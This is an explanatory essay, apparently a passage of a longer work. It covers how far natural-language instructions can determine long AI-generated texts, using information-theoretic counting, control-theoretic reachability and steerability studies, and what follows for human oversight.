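# Steering long AI outputs by instruction alone, and what it means for oversight

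## What does it mean to steer a model by instructions alone?

Instruction-only steering means shaping a long text by telling a language model, in ordinary words, what to write, without writing or editing any of the text oneself. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, is a program that has learned from a vast body of writing how to continue a piece of text. People now ask these models for whole artifacts, which are long outputs whose parts have to hold together, such as a report, a novel or a codebase (the files behind a piece of software). How much instructions can determine about an artifact matters most to an overseer who cannot edit it. Such an overseer is responsible for what the model produces, but can only read it, give instructions, reject it or stop the work.

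The manager of a water-treatment plant might need a 60,000-word operating manual in 100 sections. The manager writes a brief, which is the set of instructions the model gets before it starts. The brief contains 20 instructions in 600 words, the length of an average section of the manual. One instruction is to use language that a new operator can follow. Others limit every section to 700 words, ban the names of suppliers, and require each warning to come before the step it concerns. These are standing instructions because they apply from the first section to the last. The 700-word limit is also a constraint, meaning a single requirement that someone can check.

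### From prompt to text

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are often short words and sometimes word fragments or punctuation marks. English prose averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so the brief is about 800 tokens and the manual about 80,000. The prompt is everything the model receives before it begins to write. It consists of the brief, any documents the manager attaches, and usually some text from the company that runs the service.

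From the prompt the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling, adds that token to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The manual comes into being through about 80,000 rounds of this. If c is the prompt and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the output, the probability of a complete text is the product of all the single steps:

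P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it. Suppose that section 12 so far ends with "Before opening the pump, close the", and that the model gives "inlet" a probability of 60%, "outlet" 30% and "drain" 10%. If the model samples "outlet", that word becomes part of the text it continues, and the next steps will probably fit it.

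That is the main reason one prompt can give different outputs. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 99% at every step, the chance of drawing it at all of 500 steps would be below 1%, and one section of the manual is longer than 500 tokens. Many of the differences are harmless, such as one synonym for another, but some change which valve the operator closes.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T at 0.5, the example's probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% become about 78, 20 and 2%. As T approaches zero, the software picks the most probable token every time. Even then, two runs can differ, because servers process many requests together and tiny rounding errors vary with the mix of requests.

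Image generators have the same property. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) point out that the same prompt can produce a different picture when the random seed changes. The seed is the number that fixes the sequence of random draws, and a user who wants a particular picture usually doesn't know which seed would produce it.

A model can also take only a limited number of tokens into account at once. This limit, called the context window, has to cover the prompt, the conversation so far and the model's own output. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested models on office documents with all the files for a task in the window together, around 15,000 tokens in total. The manual is more than five times as long, but it would still fit in the windows of many current models, which hold several hundred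 thousand tokens or more. When a text outgrows the window, the software has to drop the oldest part, replace it with a summary, or keep the text in files and load a portion at a time. An instruction that is no longer in the window has no direct effect on what the model writes afterwards.

An instruction in the context window is a series of tokens, like the rest of the prompt, and it affects the output only by shifting the next-token probabilities. After models have learned to continue text, developers train them further on examples of requests carried out well and on ratings of responses. As a result, a 700-word cap in the brief makes a section more likely to end within that limit. In ordinary use, though, nothing in the sampling loop counts the words or prevents the model from going over.

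### What counts as an instruction

Vafa and colleagues distinguish a generative model's producible set, which is everything the model can generate, from its steering mechanism, which is whatever a person uses to get to one member of that set. Instruction-only steering restricts the mechanism with two conditions. The person influences the artifact only through requests in natural language, and the model composes every sentence of it. The second condition usually determines whether a borderline case qualifies.

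An instruction counts as steering only if the model still has to find the words. "Explain in section 12 that the inlet valve comes first" counts. If the manager instead tells the model to replace the third sentence with "Close the inlet valve before you open the pump," the manager has written the sentence and the model only inserts it, which is editing, even though the request is in plain language. If such requests counted, the question of how much instructions can determine would have a trivial answer, since a patient manager could dictate all 60,000 words.

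The line between instructing a model and writing the text oneself falls at the sentence, which is a slightly arbitrary convention. A manager who requires the term "operator", bans the word "simply" or supplies a pressure limit is giving instructions, because the model still writes the sentences. Supplying a finished sentence counts as writing part of the manual. If the brief quotes in full a warning whose wording is fixed by law, that warning is the manager's text, while the rest of the manual is still steered by instruction.

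Giving the model an example passage counts as steering by instructions. A plant manager can attach a section from another plant's manual and ask the model to write in the same style. The passage changes the probabilities of the model's next words, as the rest of the prompt does, but none of its text has to appear in the output. If the model copies whole sentences from the passage, those sentences count as dictation because the manager supplied their wording.

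Asking for a redraft also counts as steering by instructions alone. When a manager says "Section 40 assumes too much, write it again for someone in their first week", they identify a fault and the model writes every new word. A bare "try again" is phrased as an instruction but gives no information about what was wrong, so the manager mostly gets another random sample. A manager who repeats it until a good version turns up is selecting among drafts.

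Selecting among outputs does not count as steering by instructions. A manager who asks for three versions of section 40 and keeps the second has affected the manual without requesting anything about its content. Vafa and colleagues also treat selecting and instructing as different mechanisms. In one of their set-ups, people typed and rewrote prompts, while in another they typed a first prompt and then picked from images that the system suggested. If the manager adds "keep the second, but with the checklist from the first", the request for the checklist is an instruction.

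Stopping the model does not count as steering by instruction either, although it may be the strongest thing an overseer can do. Halting a 100-section output after section 37 prevents the remaining 63 sections but leaves the first 37 unchanged. An instruction such as "End each section with the checklist" is a request about the text, which the model may or may not fulfil, whereas a halt acts on the process and doesn't need the model's cooperation. The power to reject output or stop the model is therefore additional to the power to instruct it.

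Unlike giving instructions, editing changes the text directly, so the effect is certain and stays where the person typed. Selection can only choose among outputs that already exist. In retraining, developers train the model further, which changes the numerical weights behind every later output for everyone who uses that version. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it runs, for instance by adding a pattern associated with formal prose. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model generally lack.

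### How people come to work this way

Many people steer a model by instructions alone because its output is too long to rewrite themselves, and few do so by choice. The plant manager needs a little over four hours to read the manual once at 240 words a minute. Rewriting it would take 60 hours, even at a brisk 1,000 words an hour, leaving little reason to use a model. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found a similar problem at the company that makes Claude. Even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they could not rewrite it all. (An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, so that it can read files, run programs and act on the results with little help.)

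Laban and colleagues mention lack of time and lack of knowledge as reasons why people who hand document work to a model may not review its changes. Anthropic examined seven months of sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that people who knew more about the subject succeeded more often, but that the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. So people can commission work that they could not have written, though success rates don't show whether they could repair it. In a separate study of its own staff, Anthropic quotes an engineer who now works on databases and other areas where "previously I would've been scared to touch stuff". Some of the engineer's colleagues worried that they were losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. An engineer working in an unfamiliar area is free to edit the file, but describing the problem to the model may be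 the only thing they can do with any confidence.

Speed is another reason to steer by instruction. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, adds from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees spent managing agents, rather than doing the work itself, rose from 10% to 22%. A person with several agents waiting can answer each in a sentence or two, but fixing a paragraph by hand in one agent's files keeps all the others idle.

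Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 26, 2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, quantifies this trend. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026).

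These engineers are not pure cases of instruction-only steering, since any of them can still open a file and change it. Montoro also notes that Anthropic's filing did not define a contribution or disclose how much of the code goes into use without human changes. And a company that sells Claude and uses it this heavily is some way ahead of an ordinary employer. Still, the figures support the claim that hand-editing can become a small part of the job even while engineers keep the formal right to edit. At 45 times the volume, even an engineer who edits as much as before changes a far smaller share of the code.

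### Coherence and compliance

A plant manager reviewing a finished manual can check whether its parts fit together and whether they match the brief. The first quality is called coherence and the second compliance, and a text can have either without the other.

Imagine a manual in which every cross-reference leads to the right place, every machine keeps its name and no procedure contradicts another, but which addresses experienced engineers throughout. It is coherent, and it fails the instruction to write for new operators in all 100 sections. Now imagine one that meets each of the 20 instructions, with short sections, plain words, no supplier names and the warnings where they belong. In section 12 the operator closes the inlet valve first, and in section 71, for the same pump, the outlet valve. Nothing in the brief covers the order of the valves, so the manual complies in full and is dangerous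 to use. (Neither quality amounts to truth. A manual can agree with itself and with its brief and still be wrong about the pump.)

People confuse coherence with compliance because they can see coherence just by reading the text. A smooth text with a steady voice seems controlled, and it is easy to credit that control to the brief. To judge compliance, the reader has to check the text against the brief line by line, because a missing item leaves no visible gap in the prose.

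Checking compliance also takes different work from checking coherence. If all 20 instructions apply to every section, checking compliance means comparing each of the 100 sections with each instruction, which makes 2,000 comparisons. To check coherence, the manager has to compare the sections with one another, and 100 sections make 4,950 pairs. A brief can turn some coherence checks into compliance checks, for example with an instruction to use one name per machine throughout, but it cannot list every way the sections might clash.

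Sometimes an instruction damages coherence because the model follows it exactly. The manager asks the model to change "feed pump" to "intake pump" in section 40. The model changes it only there, as asked, so the manual now has two names for one machine.

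## How much of a long output can instructions determine in principle?

The plant manager's brief is 600 words long and the manual is 60,000, so most of the manual's content has to come from somewhere other than the brief. We can quantify this with a counting argument, without knowing what happens inside the model.

### Counting briefs and manuals

Suppose decoding is deterministic, meaning that the temperature is zero and rounding errors never change a token. The same brief then always produces the same manual, so the manager can't obtain more manuals than there are briefs to send. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so there are 2ᵏ possible briefs of k bits, and the manager can use them to obtain at most 2ᵏ different manuals.

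*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. After τ tokens, the output of a deterministic model can take at most min(|Σ|^τ, |U|^τ) different values, where |Σ| is the size of the vocabulary and |U| is the number of different inputs a user can supply at each step. When a short brief has to produce a long artifact, there are far fewer possible inputs than possible texts.

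Sampling breaks the simple count, because one brief can now lead to a vast number of manuals. Information theory supplies a replacement. Let U be the instructions and X the finished manual. The entropy H(U) is the average number of bits it takes to identify which instructions the manager sent. The mutual information I(U; X) measures how far the instructions narrow down the manual. Two relations then hold:

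I(U; X) ≤ H(U)

H(X) = I(U; X) + H(X | U)

The inequality implies that a manual cannot contain more of the manager's choices than the manager made. The last term of the equation is the variety that remains once the instructions are fixed. Random draws can make that term arbitrarily large, but none of the added variety reflects the manager's instructions.

### How many bits the brief supplies

Converting words to bits requires an estimate of how predictable English is, because a letter that the reader can predict carries little information. For his 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and told them the right letter after each miss. The person guessed 89 of the 129 letters and spaces correctly. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry 4.7 bits, but Shannon estimated that ordinary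 literary English carries about one bit per letter when the reader knows up to 100 preceding letters.

At six characters a word, counting the space, the brief has 3,600 characters, or about 3,600 bits at one bit per character. The manual has about 360,000 bits. The brief supplies 1% of the information needed to single out one manual from all the plausible English texts of the same length.

Picking among drafts hardly changes this. Choosing the best of 8 drafts adds at most 3 bits, since 2³ is 8, and choosing the best of a thousand adds about 10. Even a manager who picked from 8 versions of each of the 100 sections would add only 300 bits. Comments add more, and ten rounds of 60 words each would double the manager's input. An attached 10,000-word pump specification can add as many as 60,000 bits, far more than the brief, but those bits come from the specification's writer.

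Newer estimates support Shannon's figure for texts of moderate length. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model as the guesser and found 2.56 nats (about 3.7 bits) per token, again close to one bit per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) used a cruder method that needs no language model and found 0.74 bits per character for long prose by GPT-5 and 0.77 for human prose, so machine-written text is probably not a special case. Even if the true rate were different, the 1% would stay the same as long as that rate applied to both the brief and the manual.

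Length is a more serious complication. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated Shannon's game with four language models on web pages, Wikipedia articles and poems. At 100 characters of context, their results fell within Shannon's bounds. But for the web pages, the bits per character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. A reader who has seen twelve sections in the same format will find the thirteenth easier to predict, so one bit per character overstates the information in a long manual.

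How much it overstates depends on how uncertainty about the next character continues to decline as the text gets longer. Scheibner and colleagues discuss an older conjecture by Hilberg that this uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the length of the preceding text. Total information would then grow with the square root of the length, so a manual 100 times as long as its brief would hold ten times the information, and the brief's share would be 10%. The decline they measured is much slower than data from shorter texts had suggested, so the true share is probably nearer 1% than 10%.

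### What a small share can still settle

The manager can control more than 1% of what matters, partly because a short phrase can call up a great deal of shared knowledge. A good model will respond to the five-word instruction "Write out the Gettysburg Address" with Lincoln's speech of about 270 words, almost word for word.

Shannon replaced each letter that his reader had guessed correctly with a dash, which left only 40 of the 129 characters written out. An "identical twin" of the reader, who would make the same guesses, could rebuild the whole passage from the dashes and those 40 characters. In this sense, the model is an imperfect twin of the plant manager. If the brief mentions a standard lockout procedure (the steps that keep a machine switched off during repairs), the model can fill in a page that the manager didn't have to spell out.

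None of this contradicts the count, which limits how many different texts short briefs can produce but not how long each one is. The Gettysburg Address has a short name because people have copied it so often, but nobody has yet written the manual that the manager has in mind for this plant and these pumps, so no short name exists for it. The model fills in the usual lockout procedure, which may differ from the plant's.

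The other objection is that the manager doesn't need one exact text. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) defines a meaning as a class of sentences that are equivalent under some chosen test, even if they share no words. The chance of any one exact text approaches zero as the text gets longer, but a class can contain so many texts that the model is nearly certain to produce one of them.

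The manager's 20 instructions define such a class. Applied to 100 sections, they determine 2,000 yes-or-no facts about the manual, which takes at most 2,000 bits, less than the brief contains. The actual number is far smaller, because a standing instruction covers all 100 sections in one sentence. It also depends on what the model does by default. If a model would meet a requirement with probability q without being told, specifying it takes log₂(1/q) bits. For example, if one in eight manuals written without the instruction puts every warning before its step, the requirement takes 3 bits, the same as picking the best of 8 drafts. Requiring grammatical English takes almost no bits, because the model nearly always writes it anyway.

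So the counting argument doesn't rule out a manual that follows every word of a 600-word brief. It does show that a brief of that size cannot determine most of the manual's other features, such as the order in which the operator closes the valves, and that the model's own tendencies and, to a lesser extent, the random draws determine whatever the brief leaves open.

### What some string of tokens can elicit

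The count gives an upper limit, and a real model may fall well short of it. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far inputs can steer a system such as an aircraft or a reactor towards a wanted state, has precise terms for this shortfall. A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs can bring the system to it from a given starting point. A system is controllable if its operator can bring it to the wanted states from every starting point.

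Soatto and colleagues were the first to apply these ideas formally to language models. They conclude that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with at least a small probability, and that suitable prompts can make the result almost certain. The second conclusion depends on a postulate that, once all sentences with the same meaning count as one, the model matches inputs to outputs nearly one to one, so every meaning has a prompt that leads to it. This assumes much of what we want to find out. Their experiments are limited and concern how models represent meaning, not whether a user can steer a long text.

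In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took 5,000 Wikipedia snippets of 8 to 32 tokens each and searched for prompts of at most 10 tokens that, when placed before a snippet, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all small and old by current standards. When the target was the token that actually came next in the Wikipedia text, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time. In a smaller test, it succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model had ranked most likely. When they drew targets uniformly from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b, and prompts of four tokens or fewer moved a few tokens from least likely to most likely.

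They also proved a limit for a single attention layer, the component in which a model combines information from different tokens. Suppose the existing text pushes the layer's output away from the target by an amount d, and each added token can cancel at most γ of it. With k added tokens, the target is out of reach whenever d > kγ. Longer prompts can therefore offset more of the existing text's effect. The theorem covers only one layer, not a whole model.

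These results concern what some string of tokens could elicit, and there are far more possible strings than a person would think to write. For all but the shortest prompts, the search algorithm used gradients, which are measurements from inside the model of how changing each token would affect the output. The strings it found did not have to make sense. A plant manager writes ordinary sentences and sees only the text that comes back. Bhargava and colleagues also used up to 10 tokens of input to control one token of output, whereas the manager's brief has one token for every hundred in the manual.

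### Dialogue as a control process

Cheng and colleagues, who work at Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford, came closer to the manager's situation by using requests in plain language. They treat a conversation as a control process. It begins with an opening x₀. At each turn the user supplies an input u from a permitted set U, and the model replies with a text xₜ that can depend on everything before it. A readout map h turns the reply into a measurement yₜ = h(xₜ), such as its length or a formality score. The reachable set after t turns is

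R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U give yₜ = y }

The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening. One awkward opening could leave the set empty, so the version used in practice contains the values reachable from at least a share 1 − α of openings. For example, with four greetings as openings and α at 0.25, a sentence length of five words qualifies if the user can get it after at least three of the greetings.

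A formality score can be any number between 0 and 1, and no experiment could check them all. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the range into N tolerance bins and ask which bins the model's replies land in. They estimate the reachable set by running m independent dialogues with randomly drawn requests, where

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

p is the smallest probability at which a bin still counts, and δ is the accepted risk of missing such a bin. One dialogue misses a given bin with probability at most 1 − p, so all m dialogues miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With at most N bins, the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the second term. The first term is needed because m dialogues can't land in more than m bins.

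With bins 0.1 wide, N is 10. If δ and p are both 0.05, the second term is log(0.005)/log(0.95), or about 103.3, so 104 dialogues are enough. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google. They used 10,000 replies to approximate the true distribution and repeated the estimate 200 times. The 104 samples met the 95% target, and about 40 would have been enough.

The formula contains nothing about the model, so it is convenient for a customer who can't look inside one. But the result describes what a particular style of request achieves, so "unreachable" has a weak meaning. A bin counts as unreachable when fewer than one in twenty of the sampled dialogues would hit it, even if an ingenious user could hit it every time with a prompt outside the sample.

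The method also needs far more samples when many properties matter together. Twenty yes-or-no instructions have 2²⁰ combinations, so checking all of them would take more than a million manuals. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest coarser bins, such as safe and unsafe. Two bins would still need 72 samples at the same settings, which for the plant manager means 72 complete manuals, or 4.3 million words.

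### Asking for a degree of formality

In their main experiment with language models, Cheng and colleagues asked for a story with a stated degree of formality, such as 25.65%, and scored the reply automatically. After each miss, they told the model in the next user message whether the story was too formal or too informal, and gave both the requested and the measured score. The dialogue lasted up to five turns. They tested Gemma3-4B, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, which each have 3 to 4 billion parameters. The first message contained only the request in the zero-shot condition, and also included five sample texts, from 0% to 100% formal, in the five-shot condition.

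Without examples, no model was fully controllable after five turns, and all three leaned towards formal prose. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range of formality by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. Examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than feedback did, since both models covered more of the range after one turn with examples than after five turns without. SmolLM3-3B covered more after five turns without examples than after one turn with them.

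A model that can reach every bin may still miss the one requested. Qwen3-4B was the most accurate of the three, with a median error of 0.09 in the five-shot condition. Yet outputs in the dialogues often overshot the target instead of settling on it, even though the user reported the exact score every time. In one dialogue, Qwen3-4B was asked for a story that was 96.31% formal, and its first attempt scored 99.72%. Over four rounds of feedback, its revisions told the reader to proceed to the designated location "at once", "immediately", "without delay", and "at once" again, and no measured score fell below 99.6%. These misses are small, but the feedback barely changed the score.

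A model's results on one property did not predict its results on another. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, again with five examples, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range and Qwen3-4B covered only 7%. But Qwen3-4B was fully controllable when asked for an odd or an even number, while Gemma3-4B was not. Switching from deterministic decoding to sampling did not change the broad pattern.

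In Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable part of the formality range grew steadily with model size in the zero-shot condition. Accuracy improved mostly among the smallest models and then flattened. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

That flat stretch may not hold for the models people now use for long documents, which are far more capable than any in the test. The task is also peculiar, because a request for 25.65% formality refers to the scale of a scoring program that the model has never seen. A human writer would probably miss the target as well. The examples may have helped so much because they gave the model some idea of the scale. The experiment shows that small models can fail to deliver a simple property on request, even in a few lines of text. But no reply could exceed 100 tokens,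 about 75 words, so it provides no evidence about whether a model can hold a property steady over 100 sections.

### Control from the outside

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), a survey of ways to control generative models, describes a generative model as four nested processes: the mixing of tokens, the passage through the layers, the step-by-step generation of a text, and the interaction with the outside world. Engineers with access to the model can measure and adjust its internal state in the inner processes. In the outermost process, the user supplies a prompt and sees only the output, an arrangement control engineers call output feedback. The survey reports no newer test of which outputs prompts can reach. It recounts the formality experiment, on which Amo Alonso also worked, and adds that Gemma3-4B, prompted without examples, covered barely half the range after five turns.

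Cheng and colleagues warn that the guarantees for their reachability estimate apply only to the chosen inputs, openings and readout. That is too narrow for the use Amo Alonso and Pavone propose. They want regulators to treat such estimates as certificates because a certificate, unlike a benchmark score, holds for any distribution of prompts. Cheng and colleagues had also checked by hand that some input could produce the requested formality scores, including both ends of the scale. At least part of the gaps in the zero-shot results therefore comes from how the user asked rather than from what the models could write.

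The survey's argument about timing is stronger. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that prompting should be the last line of defence for people overseeing autonomous systems, because the inner processes have already finished when a user's correction arrives. The plant manager can object to section 40 only after the model has written it, and if the model writes all 100 sections in one go, that means after all 100 are written.

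## How close can prompting bring an output to a chosen target?

In the formality experiments, a small model had to hit a numerical target. People who commission a text usually want something less definite, and they care how close prompting can get the model's output to it. Researchers call this steerability. It is hard to measure because when a text disappoints, either the model can't write what the user wants or the user hasn't found the prompt that would produce it.

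### Two reasons for falling short

Vafa and colleagues separate the two causes with a formula. Let r(x) be the value a user places on output x, X the set of all possible outputs, S the producible set of the model, and h the output the user ends up with. Then

max r over X − r(h) = (max r over X − max r over S) + (max r over S − r(h))

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose the plant manager would give a perfect manual 100 points, the best manual the model could write 95, and the one the manager ends up with 70. The producibility gap is 5 points and the steerability gap is 25, so making the model able to write the perfect manual would close only a sixth of the 30-point shortfall. Steerability alone is a poor goal for a developer, because a model that could produce only one text would have no steerability gap but would be useful to hardly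 anyone.

Vafa and colleagues isolated the second gap by having people reproduce something the model had already made. Because the model can produce the target, any remaining distance between the target and a participant's result is a failure of steering. This method also lets researchers know each participant's goal, which they can't normally observe.

The test mainly used ten image generators, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Each of 277 people saw a target image and had five attempts to match it, revising their prompt after seeing each result. Separate raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. They judged the fifth image closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did only marginally better than smaller ones from the same family.

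Poor descriptions explain only part of this. In 54% of cases, raters thought a person's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model generated from it. Random seeds don't explain much either, since letting people choose the seed made no significant difference.

People did get closer to the target if one counts their best attempt instead of their last. On an automatic measure of similarity, the best of their five images scored 23% higher than the first. But the best of five attempts will usually beat the first even by chance, so Vafa and colleagues checked how much of the gain came from repetition. They had GPT-4o rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the images. With the same number of rewrites as the people had, GPT-4o achieved 52% of their improvement, so about half of what looked like learning to steer required no knowledge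 of the target. With 20 rewrites, it achieved 87%. The rewrites weren't purely random, because the researchers asked GPT-4o for more detailed versions, and detail may help whatever the target is.

### Reproducing a text

The same group ran a smaller test on language models. A model rewrote a news headline in some style and tone. A person who could see both versions then had five attempts to write instructions that would turn the original into the rewrite. The test covered 118 target headlines and five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results. The headline from the last attempt was closer to the target than the one from the first in 47% of comparisons, so revising the instructions did not reliably improve the result.

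Participants could not use any word that appeared in the target but not in the original headline, which stopped them from typing out the target and asking the model to repeat it. One participant had to turn "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night" into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". Unable to write "Sopranos", the participant told the model to highlight the artist's high-pitched voice, and it returned headlines about high notes. The first attempt had contained the words "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination", but by the fifth the model returned "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage".

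The test is partly a word-guessing game, because it bans words that a manager steering by instruction alone could require. The ban probably makes the headline results look worse than they would be for someone free to use any word, who could determine most of a twelve-word text by naming four or five of its words. That advantage would shrink with length, since four or five required words determine almost nothing about a manual. In one respect the test is easier than the manager's task, because participants had the target in front of them, whereas the manager has no finished manual to compare with.

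The scoring matters even more than the ban, because raters compared each result with one particular headline, while most users would accept many different texts. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which twelve people who use language models every day steered the small model Qwen3-8B towards target emails and explanations. They could prompt as often as they liked within 15 minutes but could not edit the output. Raters checked each text against four preferences, such as its audience, tone and format. Texts made by prompting alone met 3.31 of the four on average.

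That is 83% of the preferences, from a weaker model than most of those in the headline test. The figure isn't comparable with the 17% "very satisfied" figure. The researchers also chose targets that differed in obvious ways and that they knew people could reproduce. But the result fits the earlier argument that a class of acceptable texts is easier to reach than one exact text.

### Choosing instead of describing

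Zhang and colleagues also gave participants sliders, switches and menus for the preferences in their prompts, which raised the average to 3.61 out of four. A slider for "funny" compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without that word in the prompt, and enlarges or shrinks the difference. This requires access to the probabilities during generation, so a person can't do it with instructions alone.

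In Vafa and colleagues' image-selection set-up, people started with a prompt, then in each round chose between the current picture and two variations suggested by software. The software was trained on simulated users and never had access to the target. In a study of 500 people using the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, 74% of final pictures were closer to the target than the first picture when people used selection, compared with 55% when they rewrote their prompts. The average gain in similarity was about twice as large with selection. For abstract tile patterns, which are hard to put into words, 71% of final pictures were closer with selection and 56% with rewritten prompts.

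Some of that advantage may come from the rules of the comparison. The researchers scored each person's last picture, and people who selected could keep a good picture, while those who rewrote the prompt had to replace it. Even so, the result suggests people recognise a better match more easily than they describe one.

This will be hard to use for overseeing long texts. Comparing two pictures takes seconds, but the plant manager would need more than eight hours to read two drafts of the manual and choose between them. Choosing section by section would take just as long, because the number of words is the same.

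### Measuring what moved

A satisfaction rating shows that a text missed its target but not how. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats a text as a point with one coordinate for each measured property. The paper uses reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and rescales each so that the range from 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of its 8,303 sample texts. Each value comes from a fixed formula. Difficulty is given as an American school grade, which rises with words per sentence and syllables per word. The formality score rises with the number of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the number of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.

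Let z₀ be the source text, z* the target and ẑ the model's output, and let double bars stand for the length of a vector. Split the miss, z* − ẑ, into a part a that runs along the requested movement z* − z₀ and a part b at right angles to it. Then

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

miscalibration = ‖a‖ / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = ‖b‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Suppose the manager wants a harder version of one section for experienced engineers, with no change in formality. In (difficulty, formality) coordinates, the source is at (0.3, 0.4) and the target is at (0.6, 0.4), which means going from about grade 6 to grade 9. The output lands at (0.5, 0.6). It is 0.1 too easy and 0.2 too formal, so the steering error is √(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.22. The requested change in difficulty was 0.3, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The text moved a total distance of √(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.28, including an unrequested 0.2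 increase in formality, so the orthogonality is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the movement the user asked for and the movement that happened. In this example, the angle is 45 degrees. Orthogonality ignores the size of the movement, so a rewrite that barely changes the text scores 1 if its small change is all in formality.

Orthogonality also reflects more than side effects, which are changes in a property that the instruction did not ask to change. If the manager asks for equal increases in difficulty and formality and the model increases only difficulty, no other property has changed, but the orthogonality is again 0.71. In the main experiment, each request named three of the four properties, so the orthogonality scores mix true side effects with uneven delivery of the requested changes.

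### Getting the amount right and the direction wrong

The main experiment used 64 source texts of 50 to 2,048 words, with 32 goals for each. Chang and colleagues typically prompted the model to make a text slightly longer and much more formal, and when comparing models, they also instructed it to change nothing else. They sorted the scores into the same coarse steps that "slightly" and "much" stood for, so that models would not lose points because those words are vague.

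Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had a median steering error of 0.452, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had 0.429. Picking the level of each property at random would have given 0.770. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested amount of change, but they were hardly better at moving in the requested direction. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters within Llama 3.1 reduced median miscalibration, the error in amount, from 0.667 to 0.455. For orthogonality, the error in direction, the best median of any model was 0.718, or an angle of about 46 degrees. DeepSeek and Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

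Requests that mentioned difficulty but not formality give cleaner evidence of side effects. When Llama 3.3 made texts harder to read, it tended to make them more formal too. This isn't built into the scoring formulas, since a long sentence full of verbs and pronouns scores as both hard and informal. The model's steering error was also higher for requests that moved the two properties in opposite directions, such as harder but less formal (0.535), than for requests that moved both the same way (0.404). GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3 also had more trouble with opposing requests. A plant manager who asks for simpler wording in a manual may therefore also get a less formal one.

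Some side effects of prompting are more serious than a change of tone. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of mathematical proofs by 11 models, found that asking for shorter proofs led models to skip necessary steps or assert them without proof. The median loss of accuracy was 5.5 percentage points with a mildly worded request and 10.9 with a strongly worded one. The mild wording still produced 57% of the gain in conciseness, by the study's measure. Someone who checked only the length of the proofs would have preferred the strong wording, despite its greater loss of accuracy.

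Stating the desired amount as a number does not fix miscalibration either. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to write with a given formality, such as 2 out of 7, and had GPT-5 mini rate the results on the same scale. The rating rose by an average of only 0.32 points for each extra point requested, so going from the bottom of the scale to the top moved the text by about two points instead of six. When they adjusted the token probabilities directly, the rating rose by 0.61 points per point requested, still well short of 1. GPT-5 mini agreed only moderately with human raters, so the ratings are rough, but the shortfall is large.

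### Better prompts, more drafts and retraining

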